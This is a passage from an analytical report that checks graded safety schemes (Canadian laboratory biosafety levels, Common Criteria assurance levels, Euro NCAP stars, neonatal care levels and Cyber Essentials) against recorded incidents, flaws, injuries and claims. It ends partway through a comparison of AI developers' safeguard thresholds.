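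Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 361 confirmed exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022. These involved 781 people, of whom 25 had suspected or confirmed infections. Three more seroconverted, meaning their blood showed signs of infection. Most of the incidents therefore led to no known infection, and the laboratories rated 84% of the incidents as negligible or minor.

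The table also includes the 2023 count from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and later rates from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 100 licences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 5.15 |
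| 2017 | 42 | 4.64 |
| 2018 | 93 | 9.44 |
| 2019 | 61 | 6.12 |
| 2020 | 39 | 3.90 |
| 2021 | 44 | 4.28 |
| 2022 | 39 | 3.72 |
| 2023 | 63 | 6.15 |
| 2024 | 71 | 6.75 |

Balbontin and colleagues conclude that the rate has decreased since 2018. It fell by 61% between 2018 and 2022, but by only 28% between 2016 and 2022, which could be chance. Between 2017 and 2024 it rose by 45%. The direction of the trend depends on which years are compared, and most of all on the 2018 rate.

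Incidents in Canada peaked at 93 in 2018, compared with about 48 expected at the average rate of the two previous years, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. In March 2018, the Public Health Agency of Canada added questions to the reporting form with specific examples of human factors, such as deviating from a procedure. Human factors then rose from 13% of the causes laboratories cited in 2017 to 22% in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues think the new questions may explain the rise, so figures on causes before and after the change are not comparable.

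The effect on the number of incidents is less clear. Balbontin and colleagues do not know whether more incidents happened in 2018 or laboratories reported more of them, though they suggest that awareness of the duty to report had grown. The new form is a poor explanation by itself, because a lasting change should raise the count in later years too, yet by 2020 the rate was below its 2016 level. Greater awareness does not fit perfectly either. Laboratories must also report incidents without an exposure, such as finding that they hold a microbe their licence doesn't cover, and the rate of these hardly changed, from 6.96 per 100 licences in 2017 to 7.11 in 2018.

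The pandemic then disrupted the series again, as some laboratories closed and others took on COVID-19 testing. Tran and colleagues attribute the 2024 increase partly to a return to normal working and partly to laboratories' growing familiarity with the reporting process. The agency had run webinars, online courses and inspections to encourage reporting. It is trying to reduce the number of incidents while increasing the share that laboratories report, and the published rate combines both effects. The 2024 rate was not significantly higher than the average for 2016 to 2023.

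### No rate for each level

Even with perfect reporting, the trend would not calibrate the levels, because incidents are counted per licence. One licence might cover five workers and another two hundred. If everyone were equally careful, the larger laboratory would have forty times as many incidents per licence. The agency does not collect data on hours worked or workforce size. The newest analysis, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026), describes 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024, 36 of them infected or suspected to be. Technicians made up 74.5% of the total, but this could be because most laboratory workers are technicians. Tran and colleagues warn against treating such proportions as measures of occupational risk.

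The surveillance report for 2024 comes closest to a breakdown by level, because it sorts both licences and microbes by risk group. Of the 1,052 licences, 975 were for Risk Group 2 and 71 for Risk Group 3. The exposures involved 48 known microbes or toxins from Group 2 and 27 from Group 3. That is about 5 per 100 licences for Group 2 and 38 per 100 for Group 3, almost eight times as many. A reader might conclude that the stricter laboratories are much more dangerous.

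Counting exposures to higher-risk pathogens against containment level 3 would be a mistake, because many of them probably happened in less strict laboratories that lacked its protections. A hospital laboratory grows whatever is in a patient's blood sample and only then learns what it is. Tran and colleagues found that exposures often occurred when staff handled cultures on an open bench without knowing that they contained a higher-risk pathogen. Most licensed facilities are at containment level 2, and in the data for 2016 to 2024 the Group 3 bacterium *Brucella melitensis* accounted for 34% of all affected hospital workers.

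A correct count by level would still be confounded by indication, since laboratories use higher levels for more dangerous microbes. The international record has the same problem. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of incidents from 2000 to 2021 in which Group 3 pathogens accounted for 75% of accidental escapes. They also list six laboratory escapes of the SARS virus in 2003, all from BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. One would expect to find the virus in those laboratories, so the list is not evidence that BSL-2 would have contained it better.

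Statistical adjustment might help if the data included the containment level. El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents*, ran a regression on 284 Canadian incidents from 2016 to 2020. They grouped the incidents by month and dropped three months with none, leaving 57 observations. Their variables included the type of institution, the route of exposure and the education of the people exposed, but not the containment level. They found that each additional citation of human interaction as a cause was associated with 11% more incidents in the month, and each citation of a problem with operating procedures with 13% more. These figures are hard to interpret as effects on risk, because each incident adds its own causes to the month's total. A month with more incidents will therefore tend to have more citations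 of almost any cause.

A later study does report the biosafety level, at least for infections. The Public Health Agency of Canada published it in *Applied Biosafety* and summarises it in *Laboratory-Acquired Infection Risk Factors* (2025). The study compared eight incidents that led to confirmed infections with 354 that did not, from 2016 to 2023. The odds of infection were 4.5 times higher when protective equipment had failed or was inadequate, though with so few infections the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 19.3. The study also included only incidents in which an exposure had already happened, so it would miss most of the benefit of a stricter level if that level works mainly by preventing exposures.

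All eight infections occurred at containment level 2, which is very weak evidence that level 3 is safer. About 93% of licences in 2024 were for Risk Group 2, which we can use as a rough estimate of the share of laboratories at level 2. Even if level 3 gave no additional protection, so that every laboratory had the same risk of infection, the chance that all eight infections would occur at level 2 would be 0.93^8, or 56%.

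Waiting for more infections would not help much. If level 3 halves the risk and accounts for 7% of laboratory work, researchers would need roughly 250 infections for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard sample-size formula. Canada had 12 confirmed infections in the eight years of the study, including four that the researchers excluded for missing information. At that rate, 250 would take more than 160 years. Exposure incidents are a more practical measure because, at about 55 a year, there would be 250 in under five years. Researchers would need to know the level at which each incident happened and the hours people worked at each level. They would also have to compare work with the same microbe, such as opening *Brucella* cultures in a cabinet and on an open bench.

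### Exposures that nobody reports

Such a study would also depend on how many incidents go unreported. Garbuglia and colleagues think that official figures worldwide are probably too low, because many countries neither require laboratories to report incidents nor penalise those that don't. Canada requires reports, and its inspectors compare a laboratory's internal incident log with what it has sent to the agency. This check can catch incidents that the laboratory recorded but failed to report, but not those that nobody noticed. Canadian rules also exempt work with primary specimens, such as blood taken directly from patients.

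The best evidence on unnoticed exposures comes from *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), which describes nine confirmed infections. In five of them, nobody recognised the exposure until the worker fell ill, and investigators then worked backwards from the date of the illness. If these five workers had stayed healthy, their exposures would probably never have entered the national count.

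Nobody has measured the true rate of under-reporting in Canada, but we can make a rough estimate if we assume that missed exposures cause infection as often as recognised ones. There would then be five missed exposures for every four recognised, so the national system would miss more than half. With only nine cases, the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The assumption is also doubtful. Workers who know about an exposure can take preventive drugs, so recognised exposures may lead to infection less often, which would make the estimate too high. All five unrecognised cases involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, apparently swallowed, and a contaminated hand is much easier to overlook than a needle wound.

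Under-reporting probably varies by biosafety level, which makes the levels harder to compare. Staff who know they are working with a lethal microbe have more reason to notice and report a small spill than staff who think a culture is harmless. This difference would make higher levels look worse than they are compared with lower ones.

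## Common Criteria levels and later vulnerabilities

Unlike biosafety researchers, researchers who compare levels of software security have a public list of each product's level. They also have a public database of flaws found later in such products. The levels come from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of firewalls, operating systems, printers, smartcards and other products. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the process from a former evaluator's point of view. An accredited laboratory examines the product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so buyers have good reason to ask whether products with higher levels turn out to be more secure.

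### What the levels grade

The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the part of the product the laboratory will examine and the claims it will check. Functional requirements in the target describe what the product must do, such as refusing a wrong password. Assurance requirements describe the evidence the developer must supply and the checks evaluators must carry out. Common Criteria (2022), the current edition, defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), each a ready-made package of assurance requirements.

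| Level | Name | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against a specification, search for publicly known flaws | None stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design description, developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | Basic |
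| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design, source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design written in a restricted notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical description of the design, evaluators confirm all developer tests | High |

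A basic attacker, in Patel's description, has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

The level grades how deeply a product was evaluated, not how strong its security is, because the vendor chooses the security features separately. A vendor could have a product with two simple security functions evaluated at EAL5 and a much better protected one evaluated only at EAL2. Common Criteria (2009), an earlier edition, defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a product meets its security objectives. It "asserts" that more evaluation effort gives more assurance, but cites no failure data for this in that passage.

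Buyers tend to assume that a higher level also means a more secure product. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), if two products have the same necessary security features, the one with the higher level is more secure. This empirical claim can be tested against flaws found later.

### Matching certificates to recorded flaws

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest such test. The researchers collected 5,356 certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and extracted each product's level and individual assurance requirements from the published documents. They took outcomes from the National Vulnerability Database, a United States government database that lists each publicly reported flaw with an identifier, called a CVE number, and the affected products.

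The certificates do not use the database's product names, so the team wrote a program to match certificates to database entries. It required the same vendor and compatible version numbers, then compared the wording of the product names. Two researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct. For 81% of the certificates, every match was correct. The team did not measure how many true matches the program missed, and they treat their count of flaws as a lower bound.

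The program found at least one recorded flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7%. Only 684 certificates matched any product name in the database, and just over half of those had a flaw. The study has no outcome data for most of the other 93%, so they can't be assumed to be free of flaws.

The 362 products had 3,114 distinct flaws in total. In the matched data, 59% of disclosures came after certification and 41% before. An earlier disclosure does not prove that the evaluators failed, since the vendor may have patched the certified version or the flaw may lie outside the part they examined. But one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. To compare levels, the team counted only flaws disclosed while a certificate was valid.

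### Number and severity

Janovsky and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation (rho), which measures how closely two rankings of the same products agree. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, through 0, when they are unrelated, to +1, when they agree. A negative rho here means that products with stricter requirements tend to have fewer or less severe flaws. They measured severity as the average score of a product's flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

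| Requirement | Rho with number of flaws | Rho with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
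| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The assurance level had a negative but near-zero correlation with the number of flaws. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this negative about one time in six (p = 0.16). Seven of the nine individual requirements had a statistically significant correlation with fewer flaws, but all seven correlations were tiny.

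The results are better for severity, since products with higher levels had milder flaws on average, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.00004). Janovsky and colleagues describe the significant correlations with severity as strong, but that overstates a rho of −0.28, which means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. The study lists 2,927 certificates with a level, but only those for products with a flaw have an average severity, and the p-value implies that there were about 190 of these. With 190 certificates, the 95% confidence interval for rho runs from about −0.41 to −0.14.

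Configuration management, the developer's control over the versions and components of its product, had the strongest correlation with severity. It is too early to credit that requirement in particular, because the levels bundle the requirements together, and a product with strict configuration management usually has strict vulnerability assessment and testing as well. The gap between −0.35 and −0.28 is also smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

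### Do the levels make no difference to the number of flaws?

The data are too poor to conclude from the near-zero correlation that buyers gain nothing by paying for higher levels. More than nine in ten of the certificates in the comparison had no recorded flaw during their validity, in many cases probably because the program could not find the product in the database. With so many products tied at zero, rho could not have come near −1 even if every vulnerable product had been at the lowest level.

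The study also leaves out smartcards and their chips, the main products at high levels. Their makers do not primarily report flaws through the database, and Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws for the whole category. Including these products would have made the high levels look almost free of flaws because of missing reports. Leaving them out was the right decision, but the comparison is therefore mainly between low and middle levels. The excluded category is large, accounting for 712 of the 1,786 current entries in Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* in July 2025. It also makes up 32.8% of all certificates ever issued, according to the sec-certs project's statistics page, *Common Criteria*.

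The researchers also did not adjust for how many people use each product or look for flaws in it. An operating system on millions of machines probably attracts far more researchers than an obscure firewall, so it could have fifty recorded flaws to the firewall's two and still be more secure. This omission could skew the comparison in either direction, depending on which levels popular products tend to have.

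Confounding by indication would make the higher levels look worse. The standard recommends EAL6 for protecting high-value assets against significant risks, and attackers and researchers have more reason to study products that guard such assets.

Many recorded flaws may also lie in code that no evaluator examined. Under the general model in Common Criteria (2022), the certified part can be a fragment of a product, with the rest left unevaluated. The matching program could not separate flaws in the certified part from the others, so it counted every flaw in the product. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera whose evaluation assumed the local network was always trusted, which probably left the camera's network interface untested. They also cite work by Shapiro on a version of Windows certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.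 Under the standard, a flaw in an excluded part is not a failure of the level. Customers can still lose data through that part, so it makes sense to report flaws in the certified part and flaws in the whole product as separate counts.

The result for flaw remediation suggests that reporting habits could distort the counts. This requirement covers how developers receive reports of flaws and correct them, and products with stricter procedures had slightly more recorded flaws. Janovsky and colleagues write that they encountered no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones. A test in both directions would give a p-value of about 0.012, just above their significance threshold of 0.01. A developer with a good system for handling reports probably publishes more of its flaws, just as better monitoring under a stricter safeguard tier can raise the number of recorded incidents.

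### Do higher levels make flaws less severe?

The severity result is the study's best evidence that the levels do some good. It is plausible because an evaluator who examines the design might catch the worst mistakes and miss many small ones. But the researchers did not adjust for product type or year, and printers and databases may have different kinds of flaws regardless of their levels. Vendors also certify successive versions of the same product, which can share code and flaws, so 190 certificates provide less information than 190 unrelated products would.

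Average severity is also an odd measure of safety, because a product with one catastrophic flaw and twenty trivial ones has a low average, and a vendor can lower its average by reporting more trivial flaws. The severity of each product's worst flaw would be more informative. The project's analysis code, sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, calculates a correlation with the worst score but omits it from the results table.

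A better study would compare products of the same type with similar numbers of users, and count only flaws in the certified part. The United States is unlikely to supply new data for it. Patel explains that the American scheme has retired the levels and now requires every product in a category to meet exactly the same requirements. None of the 181 current American certificates on the July 2025 list has a level.

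### Disclosed and exploited flaws

The study counts disclosed flaws, which somebody has found and reported, rather than exploited flaws, which attackers have used. Many disclosed flaws harm nobody, so their number is a surrogate measure of harm. The severity score estimates how bad an attack would be, whether or not one happens. A Common Criteria level could reduce exploitation without changing the number of disclosures, for example if the remaining flaws were harder to use.

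The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes its rules. CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear way to fix it and clear evidence of active exploitation, so showing that an attack would work is not enough. Federal agencies typically have two to three weeks to fix a listed flaw. The catalogue is a closer measure of harm than the general database, but it covers only publicly confirmed exploitation and can miss targeted attacks. Such attacks may be the main threat to the government systems for which many buyers want certified products.

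Nobody appears to have published a study that links the list of certified products to this catalogue, although a less visible one may exist. Such a study would not be hard to start, because Janovsky and colleagues have already linked certificates to CVE numbers, and the catalogue lists a CVE number for each entry. The difficulty is that there would probably be too few events. If attackers had exploited one in fifty of the 3,114 flaws, there would be about 62 cases to divide among seven levels and about a dozen product types. Many of the flaws also date from before 2021, when the catalogue began.

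### ROCA and shared components

ROCA is a flaw in how a software library from the chip manufacturer Infineon generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. An RSA key has a public half and a secret private half, and keys from the faulty library had a structure that let an attacker work out the private half from the public one. Affected chips had been certified at high levels, and Patel notes that the evaluators' analysis claimed resistance to attackers of high potential. The evaluators had tested against the attacks known at the time, which did not include ROCA.

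The ROCA flaw came from one version of one library, but many products contained that version. Janovsky and colleagues' program linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 may mention an affected product that the certified product does not contain. A later paper, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to sort such references by context across 5,394 certificates.

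Certificates did not make the affected products easy to find. In June 2017 an Austrian provider sent European Union members a memo that named two vulnerable card products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the memo did not alert the Estonian government, which learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

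A product built from certified parts can also be vulnerable. A flaw called Minerva affected a certified smartcard built on a certified cryptographic library. The library offered both secure functions and faster ones. According to its security target, the faster ones had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. The card's developers probably used the faster functions by mistake.

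Shared components also complicate the statistics, because one flaw can affect many certificates. Of the 23 smartcard certificates with a recorded flaw, the program links 16 to ROCA, a flaw in a single library that all 16 products depended on. Nobody had reported the flaw before 2017, so until then those products would have appeared to have clean records. The other seven certificates share a single flaw in the chip used in Google's Titan security key. The public record for the most heavily scrutinised products in the scheme therefore contains only two separate flaws, far too few to compare one level with another.

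## Graded schemes that were checked against outcomes

Researchers have compared graded safety schemes for car crashes, premature births and cyber-attacks on companies with actual injuries, deaths or losses. These events happen often enough to compare outcomes between grades, whereas the two known smartcard flaws were too few. Nobody assigned the grades at random, so the reliability of each comparison depends on how well it accounts for other differences between the graded groups.

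### Euro NCAP stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has crash-tested new cars in laboratories since 1996 and gives each model a star rating. In the early scheme, a car could earn up to 16 points in a frontal crash and 18 in a side crash, and it moved up a star at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points.

To compare injury rates directly, researchers would have to know how far people drove each model, how often they crashed and how hard. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, avoided this by studying crashes between two cars, using Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000. Both cars are in the same collision, so the injuries in one car indicate how severe the crash was for the other. They sorted the crashes into those that injured both drivers (*x*₁), only the driver of the rated car (*x*₂), or only the other driver (*x*₃). The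 relative risk for the rated car is

*R* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / (*x*₁ + *x*₃).

The top line counts injured drivers in the rated cars, and the bottom line counts injured drivers in the cars they collided with. The formula leaves out crashes that injured nobody, which police often do not record. For severe or fatal injuries in collisions involving three-star cars, the three counts were 68, 59 and 140, so *R* was 127/208, or 0.61.

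Weight also matters, because the heavier car in a collision changes speed less. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each extra 100 kg lowered the risk of injury by 7%, and they used that estimate to remove the effect of weight.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk | Relative risk adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
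| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Three-star cars had a 34% lower risk than two-star cars before the adjustment for weight, but only a 16% lower risk after it, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier. A straight line through the adjusted figures falls by 0.12 per star, which Lie and Tingvall report as a 12% lower risk.

The evidence is weaker for the step from three stars to four. Only 59 crashes involved four-star cars, so the 95% interval for their unadjusted risk, by a standard formula, runs from 26% lower to 52% higher than the risk in three-star cars. Risk also did not clearly differ by star rating when Lie and Tingvall included minor injuries. They found this worrying because police class many neck injuries as minor, and some of these cause lasting harm.

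The paired method also has limitations. A car can achieve a low *R* by injuring more people in the other car, for instance because its front is unusually stiff. Younger drivers may survive crashes that would kill older ones, so *R* also depends on who buys each model. The method only compares cars that have crashed, so it would not detect drivers of safer cars taking more risks and crashing more often. Lie and Tingvall warn that the correlation does not prove that the rating predicts injuries. Manufacturers that care about safety may make cars that do well both in the test and on the road, whereas a car designed only to pass the test might do well only in the test.

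Later studies had more data. A 2010 comparison found that five-star cars had a 23% lower risk of fatal or serious injury than two-star cars, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues (2019) used 202,360 two-car crashes and found almost the same difference, 22%, with a margin of 4 points. They also found a 40% lower risk of death and a 42% lower risk of permanent medical impairment. Part of the difference may be due to the cars' age, since newer models tend to have more stars and cars have improved in many ways.

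These differences are smaller than the early results suggested. If the trend in the 2002 study had continued, five-star cars would have had about a 40% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than two-star cars. But Euro NCAP had changed its tests, adding a rear-end test in 2009 and revising the rating from 2012, so a five-star rating in 2015 did not mean the same thing as one in 2001. When an organisation changes its grades, it has to check them against outcomes again.

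Another comparison from 2010 found no statistically significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and deaths or severe injuries, but its estimates were too imprecise to contradict the Swedish results. For one pair of ratings, the odds of injury in the worse-rated cars could have been anywhere from 80% lower to 70% higher than in the best-rated ones.

Car star ratings have an advantage over the other schemes in this report because no rule assigns higher-rated cars to more dangerous roads or drivers. Buyers choose their own cars, but that choice has no strong built-in link to how severe their crashes will be.

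### Levels of neonatal intensive care

The American Academy of Pediatrics grades neonatal intensive care units from level 1 to level 4 (regional centres), and doctors try to send the mothers at highest risk to the most capable hospitals. A comparison of crude death rates across levels is therefore confounded by indication, and a comparison of AI safeguard tiers could be too.

English data show that crude death rates can mislead. Pillay, Seaton and colleagues (2024), in *Improving outcomes for very preterm babies in England*, studied 18,847 babies born between 27 and 31 weeks of pregnancy. Of those born in hospitals with an intensive care unit, 3.8% died in neonatal care, compared with 2.2% of those born in hospitals with a less specialised local unit. But the babies in the first group were lighter, and more of them were born at 27 weeks. Pillay and colleagues tried to match babies with similar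 recorded characteristics but gave up because the records left out too much of what made some babies sicker.

Researchers studying premature babies use the mother's travel time to a high-level hospital as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the treatment people receive but affects the outcome only through that treatment. A mother who lives near a high-level hospital is more likely to give birth there, whatever the baby's condition. If the babies of mothers who live near and far are otherwise alike, any difference in their death rates must come from the hospitals.

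Baiocchi, Small and colleagues (2010) explain the method in *Building a Stronger Instrument in an Observational Study of Perinatal Care*, using about 200,000 premature births in Pennsylvania. They calculated how much longer each mother would take to reach the nearest high-level hospital than the nearest low-level one. They then paired mothers who had very different extra travel times but were alike in the baby's weight and gestational age, insurance, neighbourhood and other respects. In their preferred analysis, which kept half of the babies, the extra journey averaged about 1 minute for the near group and 35 minutes for the far group.

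Of the far mothers, 75% gave birth at a low-level hospital, compared with 31% of the near mothers. Their babies' death rates were 1.94% and 1.55%. The estimated effect of a low-level hospital is the difference in deaths divided by the difference in hospital use:

(1.94% − 1.55%) / (75% − 31%) = 0.39 / 44 ≈ 0.9%.

The division is needed because distance changed the hospital for only 44 in every 100 mothers, so the whole difference in deaths must come from those mothers. It gives about nine additional deaths per 1,000 of those mothers (lower end of the 95% interval, 5.7).

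This method assumes that the near and far mothers have the same underlying risk, but matching can only balance what the records contain. If the far group would have had one more death per 1,000 births even with identical hospitals, the method would divide that error by 0.44 and overstate the effect by 2.3 deaths per 1,000. When Baiocchi and colleagues used all the babies, distance changed the hospital for only 18 mothers in 100, so the same hidden difference would have overstated it by 5.6. This is why they preferred to discard half of their data. Hidden differences could explain the whole result only if the far group's underlying death rate were about 25% higher than the near group's.

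The estimate also applies only to mothers whose choice of hospital depends on distance. The highest level exists for the sickest patients, but doctors may send them to a high-level hospital however far away it is, and travel time then can't be used to estimate how much they benefit.

The Pennsylvania analysis was a pilot. The full study covered 1,328,132 births in three states, mostly from 1995 to 2005, and estimated how many deaths in hospital a high-level unit prevents.

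| State | Fewer deaths per 1,000 deliveries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 7.8 | 4.1 to 11.5 |
| California | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Missouri | 12.6 | 2.6 to 22.6 |

All three intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence that the higher levels save lives. The researchers divided hospitals into just two groups, so the results do not validate each step of the scale. In the pilot, a hospital also had to deliver at least 50 premature babies a year to count as high-level, so some of the benefit could come from experience rather than equipment. The effect in Pennsylvania was almost three times that in California, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The states organise neonatal care differently, so the same grade may have a larger effect in one system than in another. High-level units also had higher infection rates in Pennsylvania and California, though rates of most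 other complications were similar.

In England, the instrument removed the apparent harm but did not show a benefit. When Pillay and colleagues divided the babies by travel time instead of by hospital, 3.1% of the near group and 3.0% of the far group died in neonatal care. In their full model, mortality was 0.1 percentage points lower in intensive care units, with a 99% interval from 1.1 points lower to 1.0 higher. They concluded that babies born from 28 weeks onwards are safe in either kind of unit. They recommend an intensive care unit for babies born at 27 weeks, because severe brain injury was more common among babies born in the local units.

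This is a rare case of researchers using outcomes to set the threshold for a stricter grade. But the evidence on deaths is less reassuring than "safe" suggests. The interval includes a reduction of 1.1 points, which would be about a third of all the deaths, as well as the 0.78 points found in Pennsylvania. The English result therefore does not contradict the American one, even setting aside the differences between the babies and hospitals in the two studies.

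### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations' defences against common internet attacks. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers check the same controls on a sample of its systems. Unlike measures in car design and neonatal care, these controls must work against people trying to defeat them.

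The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed opinions instead of counting attacks, because many organisations rarely experience an attack and victims may not want to disclose one. Among certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But confidence is a poor measure of safety, because organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, which the evaluators attributed to probable overconfidence.

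The main evidence on harm is a comparison of insurance claims. DSIT cites the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 annual review, which found that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, cited "recent insurance data" and said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. The government's page for the scheme, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, refers to 92% fewer claims.

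Those two statements differ because an organisation can make several claims, and because 92% fewer claims means a 92% lower rate only if the two groups held the same number of policies.

The number of claims also determines how precise the figure is. If two groups of equal size made 2 and 10 claims, the reduction would be 80%, but the 95% interval would run from 6% to 98%. With 20 and 100 claims, it would run from 68% to 88%. DSIT cites the 80% figure without giving the number of claims or policies.

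Self-selection is a more serious problem, because a larger sample would not reduce it. Certified organisations rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. They also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, many of them would have made few claims anyway, and the comparison overstates the certificate's effect. Self-selection could also lead the comparison to understate the effect, if organisations that hold valuable data are more likely both to seek a certificate and to attract attackers.

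Comparing organisations with the same policy is sensible because the same rules then decide what counts as a claim. But the two groups may have obtained the policy in different ways. Eligible certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can opt into £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. If this is the policy in the comparison, uncertified organisations presumably had to buy it, and those that expected incidents had more reason to buy. Some certified organisations already have larger policies elsewhere and may claim on those instead. Both would widen the gap in claims even if the controls had no effect.

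The controls still plausibly work. DSIT cites a 2015 analysis in which they mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. That is a surrogate measure, but it suggests how the scheme could prevent claims. If the controls stop common attacks, we would expect a large reduction in claims, though the published figure can't show how much of the 80% reduction is due to them. The NCSC overstates this evidence when it presents the claims figure as underscoring the scheme's effectiveness.

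Even a fair comparison of claims would not show that the scheme reduces harm across the country, because attackers who look for easy targets may skip a certified firm and attack an uncertified one. The Record reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, so attackers had many uncertified targets to choose from. The certificate could therefore protect its holders while the total number of attacks stayed the same. The claims figure also compares certified organisations with uncertified ones, not the basic level with Plus, so it is no evidence that independent testing adds anything to self-assessment.

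### Conditions for a comparison

The car and neonatal studies needed the large numbers of events they had. Even 1,779 serious crashes were too few to distinguish three-star cars from four-star cars. The studies also measured outcomes that were hard to dispute, because deaths were recorded on certificates and Swedish police used standard definitions of injury. An insurance claim is a less direct measure of harm, because a firm has to notice the attack and decide that claiming is worthwhile.

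Researchers can sometimes do without a direct measurement of exposure. Birth records supply it for neonatal care, and insurers know how many policies they have sold. The paired method uses injuries in the other car instead. This works only because the two cars in each crash go through nearly the same event, and few other hazards allow a similar comparison.

Variation in the grade that does not follow risk is harder to arrange, but ordinary administration can produce it. Hajdu, Kertesi and colleagues used the gradual spread of intensive care units across Hungary between 1990 and 2015 in *The Effects of Neonatal Intensive Care on Infant Mortality*. As units opened, the distance from a town to the nearest one changed, so families in the same town could be compared over time without distortion from permanent differences between towns. Cyber Essentials may offer a similar opportunity. In DSIT's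 survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first getting a certificate was that government contracts required it. Researchers could compare claims from similar suppliers before and after such a requirement applied to them, which would remove much of the self-selection.

However, no study design can stop a hazard from changing. The physics of a collision and the needs of a premature baby change little from year to year, so old results remain useful. But attackers adapt to defences, and the managers of Cyber Essentials review its controls every year to keep up. A claims figure from 2022 therefore measures how well that year's controls worked against that year's attacks.

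## AI safeguard tiers and the numerical targets they lack

The studies of cars and newborn babies compared one grade with another, so they did not need a target for harm. AI developers rarely run two tiers on similar models at the same time, so evaluators are more likely to check whether harm stays below a stated limit. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no such limit. They define thresholds mainly by what a model can do and describe sufficient safeguards qualitatively.

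### What the developers require

The table summarises the main misuse thresholds. The wording for OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025) comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which sets the companies' texts side by side.

| Developer | Biological or chemical threshold | Cyber threshold | Test of sufficient safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
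| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for novel weapons | None since version 3.0 | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices; Critical: help for experts with novel threats, or a full production cycle without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks; Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized" |
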